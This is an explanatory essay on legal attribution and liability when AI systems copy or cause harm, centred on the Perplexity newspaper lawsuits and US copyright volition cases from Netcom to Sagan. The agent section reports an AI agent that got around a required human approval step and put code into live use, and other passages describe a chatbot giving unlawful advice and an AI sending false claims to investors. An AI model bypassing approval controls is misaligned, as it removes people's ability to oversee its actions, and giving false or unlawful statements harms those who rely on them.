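# Who legally performs the act when an autonomous AI system copies, acts or harms

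## How the law ties an act to a person, and what happens between a prompt and a result

Attribution is the legal step of treating an event that a machine produced as the act of a particular person or company. This is usually easy with a hammer or a photocopier, because one person is plainly using it. With an AI system, one company builds it, another may run it, and someone else types a request, after which the system computes what to write or do. If the result breaks the law, a court has to decide whose act it was, and the rest of the case often depends on the answer.

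Perplexity runs an "answer engine" that searches the web and writes a reply to a user's question. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued the company in New York in December 2025, in part because the service had reproduced their articles word for word, or nearly so, on request. One request was for the first five paragraphs of an article, and another was for the contents of a named article. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) attributes the act to the user: "The user presses the button and Perplexity's answer engine automatically executes." The newspapers replied in May 2026 that Perplexity cannot blame users for the output of a system it built, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), a case page updated with later coverage.

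Two parties who do not appear in the case could also make arguments. A user might argue that she only asked a question, and that the system selected somebody else's text to answer it. If Perplexity had rented its language model from another firm, that firm might say it supplied general-purpose software and never saw the question.

Perplexity's lawyers suspect that the newspapers or their counsel typed the prompts in the complaints. If whoever types the prompt also makes the copy, then the person who copied the Tribune's article was probably acting for the Tribune. The Tribune cannot infringe its own copyright, so those examples would not be evidence of infringement by anyone.

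### The parties, and the one that cannot be a party

Four roles recur in these disputes. The developer trains the model. The operator runs the AI system or offers it to others, and may be the same company as the developer. The user gives the system its instruction. The injured person is whoever the result harms, such as a newspaper whose article the system copied or a business whose computers it broke into.

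Real supply chains are longer. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, lists seven steps from collecting data to monitoring the finished system. A different firm may carry out each step. In the paper's example, a healthcare provider hires a contractor to build a diagnostic tool. The contractor obtains a general model from a developer and trains it further on medical data that a specialist supplier helped to prepare. A software house may write the program around the model. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds the firms that supply tools, such as the software through which a model clicks and types in a web browser.

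The AI system itself is missing from the list because it has no legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. Human beings have it, and so do companies. An AI system does not, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, as the Law Commission points out. It also cannot own property or pay damages, an article in the Solicitors Journal adds, and so lawyers have to trace liability back to a person or company behind it. (Some writers would change this by granting AI systems a form of personality.)

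Sometimes there may be no person or company liable for a harm, which the Law Commission calls a "liability gap". The Commission does not treat every gap as a defect, since the law already leaves plenty of harm without a remedy. The question is whether a given gap defeats the purpose of the rule. A gap does not arise merely because nobody wrote the offending words. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 to advise businesses. It told owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had programmed those answers, but somebody had decided to release the chatbot to the public.

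### Three routes to a defendant

Lawyers usually start with direct liability, the simplest claim, which is that the defendant did the prohibited act. According to a draft statement on English law, as summarised by Meghan Higgins of the law firm Pinsent Masons, liability usually falls on the person or company whose voluntary action or inaction caused the harm. American copyright law has its own version of this idea, the volitional conduct requirement, under which the defendant's own conduct must be close enough to the copying to count as its cause.

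A claimant can also argue that the defendant is liable for an act that somebody else did. This is called secondary liability, and in copyright it has two forms. Contributory liability falls on a person who intentionally brings about another's infringement. Vicarious liability depends on the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer, or control over them, and does not require the defendant to be at fault. Outside copyright, the familiar example of vicarious liability is an employer who is liable for an employee's wrongs.

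Secondary liability requires a wrongdoer, and an AI system cannot be one because it is not a legal person. If a chatbot writes something unlawful, it has committed no wrong for which its operator could answer. The Solicitors Journal reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose legal statements carry weight but do not bind courts, reached much the same view in July 2026. The taskforce concluded that vicarious liability is hard to apply to an AI system directly, although an employer may still answer for a human employee who causes harm by using one. The law of agency, under which a principal answers for a legal agent, runs into a similar difficulty. In practice, then, secondary liability tends to depend on a human user who did the act. The newspapers suing Perplexity therefore claim first that Perplexity copied the articles, and "in the alternative" that its users did and Perplexity must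 answer for them.

The remaining route is negligence, which largely avoids the question of who performed the final act because the wrong is the defendant's earlier carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons no one can discover. A court hearing that claim would ask what precautions the manufacturer took, and would not need to decide whether the manufacturer "did" the injuring. It could ask the same about the seller and the firm that trained the model, and more than one of them might be liable.

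### Strict liability, fault and intent

Finding a possible defendant does not settle what the claimant has to prove about that defendant's care or state of mind.

Some wrongs require knowledge or intent. For perjury, the prosecution must prove that the witness knew the statement was false or did not believe it to be true. The Law Commission considers a related offence under English law, making false statements to investors, which requires that the maker knew the statements were false or was reckless about their truth. In its example, an AI system that writes to a company's investors learns that false claims sell better and starts making them. No employee read the messages before they went out, so the prosecution may struggle to show that anyone knew they were false. Other wrongs, mainly negligence, require only that the defendant fell below a reasonable standard of care. Under strict liability,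 a defendant who did the prohibited thing is liable, however careful or well-meaning.

Direct copyright infringement is a strict liability wrong in the United States. Perplexity itself says the newspapers must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. Neither point concerns what the defendant knew or how careful it was. A person who copies an article believing it is free to use has still copied it, though a defence such as fair use may be available.

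This is why the question of who performed the act is most pressing in copyright. Any event has many causes. When an answer engine reproduces an article, the user's prompt was necessary, and so were the model, the search index, the data centre and the electricity supply. A judge can dismiss a negligence claim against the electricity company because it did nothing careless, or a fraud claim because it knew nothing. Under strict liability, neither ground is available. Unless the court has some other way to decide which contributors made the copy, it must treat all of them as having made it, or none.

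Legislators can solve the problem by specifying in advance who is liable. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their own law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, without proof of fault. Under the US Copyright Act, by contrast, "anyone" who violates the owner's exclusive rights is an infringer, and judges have to work out who that is.

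### What a chatbot does with a prompt

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights before anyone writes a prompt, by training the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The training program adjusts the weights after each error. According to the Law Commission, a person reading day and night would need thousands of years to finish the text used to train a leading model. The developer or a later firm may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular task.

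When a user sends a prompt, the operator's software joins it to the earlier conversation and to standing instructions that the operator wrote and the user normally does not see. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A 300-word answer takes roughly 400 rounds.

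It matters in court that no person selects any sentence of the answer and that the same prompt may produce a different answer a minute later. Yet the output can match an existing text exactly, because if a passage appeared many times in the training data, the model may assign a very high probability to each next word of it. Even the developer often cannot explain why the model produced a particular answer.

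Retrieval adds a search to this procedure. Perplexity describes it in four steps, taken from the newspapers' complaints. The system receives the prompt, fetches related documents, combines them with the prompt, and passes the result to the language model, which writes the reply. Because the article is now part of the model's input, the model can use it without having memorised it.

Retrieval also creates more copies. The newspapers allege that Perplexity's crawlers copied their pages to build a search index, and they make a separate claim over the text that reached users. Perplexity's motion challenged the second claim, where it could point to a user's request, but not the first. Users also differ in how much they choose. Someone who asks for the full contents of a named article has chosen the work and asked for a copy, while someone who asks what happened in Chicago yesterday has done neither,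 and the search software picks the article.

### How an AI agent works

A chatbot stops once it has written its answer, but an AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and can change things outside the conversation. The law firm Baker McKenzie observes that this ability to act brings agents under laws about conduct, such as contract, tort and computer access law, in addition to the content rules that already apply to chatbots.

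An autonomous AI system runs the same kind of language model in a loop. The operator's software gives the model the user's goal, a description of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model writes a plan or a next step, often as a request to use a tool, such as running a search, opening a file or clicking a point on the screen. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the record. Then the model runs again with the longer record. The loop ends when the model writes that it has finished, when it reaches a limit the operator set, or when a person stops it.

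In the Law Commission's example, an AI agent told to plan and book a holiday would choose a destination, look for rooms within the budget, buy the flights and save the boarding passes. The user asked for a holiday, but not for that particular hotel or for the website whose terms of sale the agent accepted.

Since the model only produces text, the software around it determines what happens. An operator can have that software refuse certain requests or hold them until a person approves. An agent may get around these controls if they are poorly built. A member of IMDA's working group described an AI agent that had repaired a fault in a company's code and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step and put the change into live use. The company's rule was clear enough, but the access it had given the agent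 made the bypass possible.

AI agents can also hand work to other AI agents. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, describes a person giving an AI agent one task, which the agent divides among thousands of subagents. By the end, no human can easily reconstruct who, or what, decided each step.

### Where people make choices

People have shaped the loop at five points, however long it runs. The table condenses a longer one that shows what each party controls, drawn up by IMDA's working group.

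| Choice | Who usually makes it | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer, sometimes with a data supplier | Which texts and images shape the model | Which of them the model will reproduce, and when |
| Design | Developer and operator | Training method, safety limits, standing instructions, use of retrieval or an agent loop | The response to a particular request |
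| Deployment | Operator | The purpose of the system, its audience and the warnings they receive | What people will in fact ask of it |
| Permissions | Operator, and a user who connects accounts | Which sites, files and payment methods the system can reach, and which steps need approval | Which of these it will use, and in what order |
| Instruction | User | The goal, and any limits the user thinks to state | Every step the user did not specify |

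One company may make four of these choices, or all five if it uses its own system. When different parties make them, the developer tends to have the most influence over how the model behaves but know the least about what a given customer will do with it, as IMDA notes. Parties nearer the user know more about the task but have less influence over the model.

The first three choices normally come before the prompt, as do most permissions. Perplexity therefore has good grounds for saying that the complaints identify no human act between prompt and output except the user's. That may not help Perplexity if a court also considers what happened before the prompt, when the company built an index of news articles and connected it to a system that writes answers. Perplexity replies that building and configuring such a tool is too remote from any particular copy to count as making that copy. This argument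 is strongest when the user has named the article, and it weakens as the instruction gets shorter and leaves more to the system.

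## The rule that a direct infringer must act: from Netcom to Sagan

Perplexity's account of a user who presses a button resembles a 2008 ruling about television recorders, one of a line of American cases that began in 1995, when copyright owners sued an internet company over texts that a critic of Scientology had posted online. In each case a machine had made a copy or was about to, more than one party was involved, and the judges had to decide which of them did the copying.

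### Strict liability meets the network

The Copyright Act gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it in copies. A copy is a physical object in which the work is "fixed", meaning stored stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it for more than a fleeting time. Computer memory can be such an object. In *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), a repair firm switched on a customer's computer, which loaded the operating system into working memory (RAM), where it stayed while the technician read an error log. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the firm had copied the software.

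Computers on a network also briefly store whatever they pass on. Direct infringement is a strict liability wrong, so every company along the route of an infringing message might have made an unlawful copy without knowing what the message contained. *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Goranin, 2025) describes the volitional conduct requirement as a response to the harshness of this "RAM copy rule".

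### Netcom: a message board and a photocopier

Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister who had turned against the church, posted portions of works by its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. He dialled into a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from his home for about 500 paying users. Klemesrud's computer stored each message and passed it to Netcom, one of the largest US internet access providers. Netcom's software automatically copied the message, kept it for eleven days and sent it on, and within hours Usenet servers around the world had copies.

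The copyright owners asked Klemesrud and Netcom, who provided Erlich's access, to shut him out. Klemesrud asked the owners to prove that they held the copyrights, but they declined. Netcom replied that it could not exclude Erlich without cutting off everyone else on Klemesrud's bulletin board. The owners sued Erlich, Klemesrud and Netcom.

In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services Inc*, Judge Whyte (1995) accepted that Netcom's computers had made copies but refused to hold Netcom directly liable for them. Netcom had only installed and maintained a system that forwarded messages automatically. Whyte compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use the machine, and who is at most a contributory infringer if a customer copies something unlawfully. He reasoned that holding Netcom directly liable would make the operator of every other Usenet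 server in the world liable too, when Erlich, the user who had posted the messages, could already be held liable for the copying. Even under strict liability, Whyte concluded, "there should still be some element of volition or causation", which is missing when somebody else uses the defendant's system to make a copy.

The owners objected that Netcom had ignored their warning. Whyte thought this irrelevant to direct infringement but relevant to contributory infringement, which depends on knowledge. He left the contributory claim open for trial because Netcom admitted that it had not looked at the messages after the owners complained. The vicarious liability claim failed because Netcom charged a fixed fee and got no direct financial benefit from Erlich's posts.

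Whyte reasoned that Netcom's copying was automatic, temporary and indiscriminate, and that another person had started it. He did not need to say which of these facts was decisive, because Netcom, unlike later defendants, could rely on all of them.

His choice of the word "volition" was also odd. Denicola (2016) points out in *Volition and Copyright Infringement* that in ordinary tort law, a movement without volition is something like a muscle spasm or a lurch during sleep. Netcom had plainly chosen to run its servers. On Denicola's reading, it lacked a connection to Hubbard's works in particular, which it carried only because Erlich had put them into the system.

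### CoStar: the employee who clicked "accept"

Congress dealt with part of the problem in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Its "safe harbours" protect internet companies from most remedies if they meet certain conditions, such as promptly removing infringing material after a proper notice. A company called CoStar then argued that the safe harbours had replaced Whyte's rule, so that any company outside them was strictly liable again.

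CoStar owned a large collection of photographs of commercial buildings. LoopNet ran a website where estate agents advertised such buildings, and some agents were using CoStar's photographs. CoStar had found 112 of its photographs on the site by late summer 1999 and more than 300 by September 2001, when the site held about 33,000 in total. Text in an advertisement went live automatically, but a LoopNet employee first glanced at each photograph to check that it showed commercial property and carried no obvious copyright notice. Visitors could see the photograph only after the employee clicked an "accept" button.

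Judge Niemeyer (2004) wrote the opinion in *CoStar v. LoopNet* for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states. He rejected the argument about Congress because the 1998 Act expressly preserves a company's other defences. Congress had set a minimum level of protection, and courts could still decide who infringes. He held that a direct infringer must be someone who "causes in some meaningful way an infringement", and that owning a machine that others misuse is not enough. The employee's click did not make LoopNet a direct infringer, because it took seconds and only kept some pictures out. He compared LoopNet to the owner of a photocopier who stations a guard to turn away customers carrying obviously copyrighted material.

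Judge Gregory dissented. He accepted Whyte's rule but thought it covered only passive systems, and that a person who decides whether a photograph will appear is not passive. He imagined a printed LoopNet magazine. A reader submits Edward Steichen's 1905 photograph of the Flatiron Building and falsely claims to have the rights. An intern likes the picture, does not recognise it, corrects the file format and approves it for the next issue. Gregory argued that surely nobody would excuse the publisher because the intern had looked for only a few seconds, or because the reader had started the process.

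The majority has a partial answer. The magazine prints new copies after the intern approves the picture, but the LoopNet subscriber had put the photograph on LoopNet's computers before any employee saw it. This difference helps LoopNet more on the charge of copying than on the charge of displaying the photograph to the public, which could not happen without an employee's click.

### Cartoon Network: who works a recorder in someone else's building

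In *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, considered a video recorder that the cable television company Cablevision had announced in March 2006. An ordinary digital recorder stores programmes on a disk near the television, but Cablevision planned to keep the disks at its own facility and let customers operate them by remote control. It told the studios and networks about the plan but did not ask them for a licence, and they sued.

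The system worked as follows.

1. Cablevision gathered the channels it carried into one stream of data and split the stream in two. One half went to customers' televisions as usual.
2. The other half passed through temporary stores called buffers. One buffer held no more than 1.2 seconds of programming, and the next held a tenth of a second of each channel.
3. At the smaller buffer, the server checked automatically whether any customer had asked to record what was passing through.
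4. If a customer had, the server copied the programme to a part of a hard disk that belonged to that customer alone. Two customers who recorded the same film therefore had two separate copies.
5. When the customer chose the programme from a list of recordings, the server played that copy back to the customer's television.

The customer requested a recording by picking a programme from an on-screen guide or by pressing "record" while watching. Several parties influenced what was recorded. Cablevision decided which channels to carry and could limit which of them customers recorded. The networks decided what to show and when, and the customer decided which programme to record.

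In the trial court, Judge Denny Chin held that Cablevision would be making the copies, although at the customer's request. He reasoned that the company owned and ran the equipment, had a continuing relationship with the customer and chose the channels. The system was also far more than a single device, since it needed a network of computers and staff on duty around the clock.

The Second Circuit reversed. Judge John Walker, writing for the court, saw only two possibilities. Either Cablevision made the copy by designing, housing and maintaining the system, or the customer made it by ordering the system to copy a specific programme. He thought the answer was clear for a video cassette recorder, where the copier is "the person who actually presses the button" and not the manufacturer or owner of the machine. A Cablevision customer did much the same thing, and Walker saw no good reason to treat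 that customer differently from someone using a video cassette recorder.

Walker conceded to Chin that, by choosing the channels, Cablevision came closer to the copying than the owner of a photocopier does, because customers bring their own material to a photocopier. But Cablevision did not control which programmes a channel showed, whereas in a video-on-demand service it picked the individual films and made them available in advance. He decided that control over channels was not "sufficiently proximate" to the copying to displace the customer as the person who made the copies.

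The court treated the buffers differently. No customer had asked Cablevision to buffer anything, and the buffers would have filled even if nobody recorded a programme. Everyone agreed that Cablevision itself did the buffering. The court excused it because data that lasts at most 1.2 seconds is not "fixed" and so is not a copy.

The parties' choices also limited what the judges could decide. The studios had alleged only direct infringement, and Cablevision had given up any defence of fair use. Walker wrote that narrowing direct liability was acceptable because contributory liability "stands ready" to protect copyright owners, although the studios had disclaimed it. He did not decide whether a company might contribute so much to a copy that it is directly liable even though somebody else made it.

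### The copy shop with a clerk

Chin had relied on *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a case about course packs, the bundles of readings that American professors assign. Professors gave their materials to a commercial copy shop, which photocopied long extracts and bound them for sale to students. Although the professors chose every page, nobody seriously disputed that the shop had done the copying.

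Walker distinguished the shop because it had employees. A human employee who is asked for a copy chooses to operate the machine, whereas an automatic system carries out commands automatically. It follows that a shop infringes if its clerk copies the customer's book, but probably not if the clerk points the customer to a self-service machine, even though the customer gets the same pages either way.

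Denicola agrees that an employee's decision is enough to attribute a copy to a company, but not that it is necessary. If Netflix streamed films without a licence, a court would surely hold it directly liable, although the subscriber picks the film, clicks the button and deals with no human being. The same goes for a website that offers pirated songs. In both examples the company chose which works to offer, and it remains responsible for that choice when a user clicks.

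Denicola argues from these cases that courts tend to find volition missing when a company could prevent the infringement only by policing its individual customers. This test does not depend on who pressed a button. Netcom would have had to watch everybody's messages, whereas Netflix could leave the film out of its catalogue. Cablevision falls between them, since it could drop a channel but could not pick the programmes on it, and the test does not obviously settle that case. It does explain why judges who disagree about the word "volition" so often reach the same results.

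### Aereo, and why the rule survived it

The Supreme Court had a chance to rule on whether a direct infringer must act in a 2014 case against Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet to paying subscribers. When a subscriber asked for a programme, Aereo's equipment assigned her a tiny antenna, recorded the broadcast in a folder reserved for her and streamed that recording to her alone. The broadcasters claimed that Aereo was infringing their exclusive right to perform their programmes publicly, which is separate from the right to make copies.

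Writing for six of the nine justices, Breyer (2014), in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc*, agreed with the broadcasters. The Supreme Court had held in 1968 and 1974 that cable companies did not perform the broadcasts they relayed, and Congress rewrote the Copyright Act in 1976 so that they did. Breyer reasoned that Aereo was so much like a cable company that it performed too. A passage reproduced in JPTOS's *Am. Broad. Co. v. Aereo, Inc* acknowledges that a cable system transmits constantly, while Aereo's equipment stayed inert until a subscriber asked for a programme. The majority saw no reason why this difference, "invisible to subscriber and broadcaster alike", should change the result.

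Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two colleagues, would have decided the case on volition. He accepted that Aereo ran its system voluntarily and that no performance would have occurred otherwise, but the same was true of a copy shop. The issue usually depends on who selects the content. A video-on-demand company selects its own, while Aereo's subscribers chose from whatever was on the air, so Aereo resembled a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. Scalia therefore thought Aereo was not directly liable, but left open whether it was secondarily liable. Truth on the Market's *Why the Supreme Court's Aereo Decision Protects Creators Without Endangering the Cloud* (2014) argued that Aereo should have lost under Scalia's test as well.

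Scalia called the volition requirement a "simple but profoundly important rule". Denicola replies that it was hardly settled law. The Supreme Court had never used the word "volition" in a copyright case, and in 2016 he counted eight federal appeals courts that had never discussed it as a condition of infringement.

Copyright owners then argued that the requirement no longer applied, because the majority had held Aereo liable even though its subscribers pressed the buttons. The appeals courts disagreed. The Ninth Circuit kept the requirement in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), in which a publisher of adult photographs sued a company that gave customers access to Usenet. The Fifth Circuit, one of the eight courts on Denicola's list, adopted it the same year in *BWP Media v. T & S Software*, a case about celebrity photographs that users had posted on a web forum. According to Copyhype, a blog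 on copyright law, judges treated the majority's silence about volition as acceptance of the requirement.

Silence is weak evidence of approval, and Copyhype calls it surprising that later courts followed the dissent more closely than the majority. But the appeals courts had a reasonable case for doing so. Breyer applied a statutory definition of "perform" that Congress had written with cable companies in mind. As Walker had noted in the Cablevision case, the Act does not define "reproduce" or the verb "copy", so a ruling about who performs a work need not decide who copies it.

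The Ninth Circuit applied the rule again in *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), after a property photography firm sued a large listings website. To show volitional conduct, the owner had to prove that the website did at least one of these things:

- exercised control over the copying, beyond the general operation of its site;
- selected material for upload, download, transmission or storage;
- instigated the copying, storage or distribution.

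Zillow's automatic handling of photographs from agents' and listing services' feeds did not meet this standard. But Zillow was liable for 3,921 photographs that its staff had selected and tagged for a searchable home-design section. The factors usefully separate facts that Whyte had run together in 1995, and any one of them is enough to meet the standard. They are in tension with *CoStar*, where employees looked at every photograph before it appeared. The difference may be that Zillow's staff were choosing pictures to use, while LoopNet's employees were checking for ones to reject.

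### Copies that no user asked for

In every case that defendants won, a user had requested the particular work or put it into the system. The defence is much weaker when the system fetches something on its own.

MP3tunes ran an online locker where people stored their music. When a user uploaded a song, the company's software retrieved the album's cover art from Amazon's website and added it to the locker. Users chose the songs but did not ask for the pictures. A jury held the company directly liable for copying the cover art, although no employee had chosen a particular cover or triggered the copying. The trial judge, whose 2014 ruling Denicola cites, found the verdict reasonable because the company had created the feature that retrieved the images. The Second Circuit upheld the result in *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016).

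A similar issue arose in *BWP Media v. Polyvore* (2019). Polyvore let users clip pictures from other websites and arrange them in collages. The law firm Robins Kaplan reports that the Second Circuit revived a claim against the company because it was unclear whether its website had made further copies that users had not requested. A single click may therefore lead to one copy made by the user and several more made by the company.

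### Sagan: giving the order without pressing the button

William Sagan acquired a large collection of bootleg concert films and videos from the 1960s and 1970s. According to Clarida (2024), in *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, Sagan knew about the licensing problem and went ahead anyway. From 2006 a company he controlled sold the recordings as downloads. He chose which concerts to include and told his chief technology officer to digitise them and put them online.

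Music publishers sued, and the trial court held both Sagan and the company directly liable. In *ABKCO v. Sagan* (2022), the Second Circuit reversed the ruling that Sagan himself was directly liable. The court wrote that the evidence showed "only instructions and plans", with nothing to suggest that he had pressed the button himself. The jury's award of $189,500 stood. The Supreme Court declined to hear the publishers' appeal in October 2023.

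This stretches Walker's phrase a long way. He had used it to choose between a customer and the company whose machine she was operating. In *Sagan*, no customer was involved when the copies were made, only an employer and an employee following orders. Ten years earlier, the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, had reached the opposite result on similar facts. An archbishop had told a priest to post a monastery's translations on a website, and the court held the archbishop directly liable. The court did not decide whether copyright law requires volitional conduct, because the archbishop's conduct would have satisfied that requirement anyway.

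### Two readings of one rule

After *Sagan*, the rule has two competing versions. Under the first, the person who pressed the button makes the copy. Under the second, "volition" is an unfortunate name for proximate cause, and a defendant is directly liable if its conduct caused the copy closely enough for the law to hold it responsible.

In *Polyvore*, two Second Circuit judges disagreed about whether volition is distinct from causation. Walker maintained that it is, that courts in his circuit had applied a volition requirement, and that proximate cause would bring "confusing baggage" from negligence law into copyright. Judge Jon Newman replied that courts writing about "volition" had really been explaining causation and should call it causation. The Ninth Circuit had already taken Newman's side in *Giganews*, where it said that "volition" does not refer to an act of willing or choosing.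 Clarida also agrees with Newman, and notes that Walker's own opinion in the Cablevision case is full of causal language.

Comparing the results helps to test both readings.

| Case | Who picked the work | What set off the copying | Who made the copy, according to the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Netcom* (1995) | User | User's posting | User |
| Course packs (1996) | Professor | Shop employee operating a photocopier | Shop |
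| *CoStar* (2004) | Subscriber | Subscriber's upload, before an employee's click | Subscriber |
| *Cartoon Network* (2008) | Customer, from Cablevision's channels | Customer's remote control | Customer |
| *MP3tunes* (2016) | Company's software | User's upload of a song | Company |
| *Sagan* (2022) | Sagan | Employee acting on Sagan's orders | Not Sagan personally |

The button test fits the course packs and the television recorder well, but not the cover art, where the company was liable even though the last human act was the user's upload. It also fits *CoStar* poorly, because LoopNet was not liable although one of its employees pressed a button for each photograph before it went public. Proximate cause can explain every row except the last, though partly because it is flexible enough to explain almost anything.

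Clarida tries to make it more definite by borrowing from tort law. A court would first identify everything necessary for the copy to exist, including the machine. It would then ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor", the phrase in New York's standard jury instructions, under which several people can each be a cause of the same injury. Finally, it would look for an intervening cause, an independent act by someone else that breaks the causal link to the defendant. A customer's decision to record a film usually breaks the link to the company that built the recorder, so Netcom and Cablevision would still win.

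An employee who follows orders does not act independently in that way. Clarida compares Sagan to the passenger in a 1994 New York case who suggested chasing a drunk driver to get his number plate. The other driver died in the high-speed pursuit, and the court let the claim against the passenger proceed even though he had not been at the wheel. By the same reasoning, Sagan could be directly liable along with his brother-in-law.

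The drawback of a proximate cause test is uncertainty. Clarida acknowledges that scholars have mocked proximate cause for a century as a term that can mean whatever a court needs it to mean, but he prefers it to a clear rule that gives bad answers. A company deciding whether to launch a product may prefer the clear rule, because proximate cause is often a question for a jury. Netcom defeated the direct infringement claim without facing a jury.

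### Is it only a sorting rule?

Copyhype objects that the button test assumes a single culprit, whereas in tort law several people can be liable for the same harm. A 1931 Supreme Court decision supports this objection. The Court saw no reason why a radio station's liability for an unlicensed broadcast should rule out the liability of a hotel that relayed it to guests. The idea that only one party can be responsible may come partly from a misquotation. In *Fox v. Dish* (2014), a case about home recorders, the Ninth Circuit repeated a trial judge's finding that the user was the "most significant and important cause" of the copy, a phrase the judge attributed to a leading treatise on torts. An earlier Copyhype post points out that the treatise's wording is "so significant", which can apply to any number of people, while "most significant" can apply to only one.

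Copyhype also complains that the rule ignores the work of designing and running a system, so a company can avoid direct liability by automating its service or making the user click first. This is a fair criticism of the button test but less fair of the cases as a whole, since the result in *MP3tunes* depended on what the company had built. If design always counted, the photocopier owner would be liable again, and so would Netcom. Only some kinds of design should count, and Denicola's proposal to look at whether the company has a link to the specific work seems the most promising way to decide which.

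The rule has little basis in the statute, as critics say, since the Act's definition of an infringer does not mention volition. Scalia argued that the text implies it because the Act prohibits copying protected works, not copying in general. On his reading, the defendant's conduct must therefore be directed at the plaintiff's material. Clarida finds this puzzling, because if the conduct already violates the Act, it is hard to see what the word "volitional" adds.

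The Act's text requires somebody to have done the copying, but does not help much in deciding who. Sagan's opponents relied on the owner's exclusive right "to do and to authorize" copying, since Sagan had certainly authorised it. But Clarida, who wants the same outcome as the opponents, points to a 1976 committee report in which Congress explained that "authorize" was there to cover contributory infringers.

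The rule changes what a copyright owner must prove. A direct claim needs no evidence of knowledge, control or profit, whereas the lack of a direct financial benefit was enough to defeat the vicarious claim against Netcom. Defenders of the rule nonetheless say that little depends on it. Scalia wrote that its purpose was to "channel the claims against" defendants "into the correct analytical track", meaning direct or secondary liability, rather than to excuse them. *Netcom* supports him, since the contributory infringement claim survived.

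The defence also depends on the reach of secondary liability, which the Supreme Court narrowed in *Cox v. Sony* in 2026. Copyhype concludes that courts should now reconsider direct liability as well, and replace the button test with proximate cause. A proximate cause test would still excuse an access provider that copies all traffic alike. Companies like Cablevision, which build a service around other people's works and let the customer make the final click, would be more likely to be held liable.

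## Who copies when a generative AI system answers a prompt

In the older cases, a machine reproduced something that a person had put into it or picked from a list. A generative system writes an answer, and any protected text in that answer may come from an article the user named, an article the software found, or the material that trained the model. Perplexity argues that the user makes the copy, because nothing happens until somebody types a prompt. As of March 2026, courts had not yet considered this theory for a generative search engine (Garhart, *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*, 2026). Aaron Moss, a copyright lawyer quoted in Copyhype's *Pressing the reset button on volitional conduct* (2026), expects volition to shape the next phase of litigation over AI outputs, now that *Cox* has narrowed secondary liability.

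### Perplexity's argument

Perplexity first moved to dismiss the newspapers' claims about its answers in early 2026. The newspapers then rewrote their complaints, and Perplexity filed a new motion on 17 April. It asks Judge Loretta Preska to dismiss the claim that the company directly infringes when an answer contains newspaper text, along with the secondary liability claims. Even if she granted the whole motion, the case would continue on the claim over the search index. The direct claim still matters because it could bring damages of up to $150,000 for each work, as Garhart notes.

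Perplexity reads the earlier cases to mean that the user is the direct infringer if a service copies automatically and only when a user asks, but that the company is if its service copies without a request, as MP3tunes did with its cover art. Perplexity says it is not the direct infringer, because all four steps of its retrieval process are automatic and begin only when a user sends a prompt.

The main precedent is the ruling that Cablevision's customers made the copies on its remote recorder. Perplexity claims to be further from the copying than Cablevision was, because nobody alleges that its answer engine exists only to reproduce newspaper articles. It also quotes a 2019 opinion by Preska herself, which says that owning a platform that others use for illegal copying is not enough. Its lawyers use both readings of the volition rule. They quote the button test from *Sagan* and then Judge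 Newman's language from *Polyvore* about a close causal link between the defendant's conduct and the copy.

The prompts in the complaints suit this argument well. One asked for "exact passages" and another for quotes from the reporting "in detail". Some went through Sonar, an interface through which other software queries Perplexity's system. Perplexity suspects that the newspapers wrote these prompts themselves. It calls the prompting "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour and says that it was the proximate cause of the copies.

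Perplexity also stresses how few examples the newspapers give. The Tribune lists more than 3,200 registered copyrights and gives examples for six works, while the Times gives five out of what it says are millions. The small number matters more if the user is the copier, because the newspapers would then need a user for each copy. They infer from the eleven examples that the system reproduces nearly everything they publish. Judge Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, accepted a similar inference in a suit by the publisher Ziff Davis, which had prompted ChatGPT to reproduce its articles without their copyright information. Because ChatGPT had produced such copies for the publisher, Stein thought it plausible that other people had received them too. The claim was about distributing copies stripped of that information, so his ruling supports the newspapers only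 indirectly.

Perplexity's argument is less convincing for ordinary uses of the product. Its brief gives examples of normal questions, such as how many bedrooms the White House has and how many Vermeer paintings exist. Someone who asks the Vermeer question wants a number and has not named an article. If the answer repeats three paragraphs of a newspaper feature, the software selected that feature, much as it seems to have been with the cover art in *MP3tunes*.

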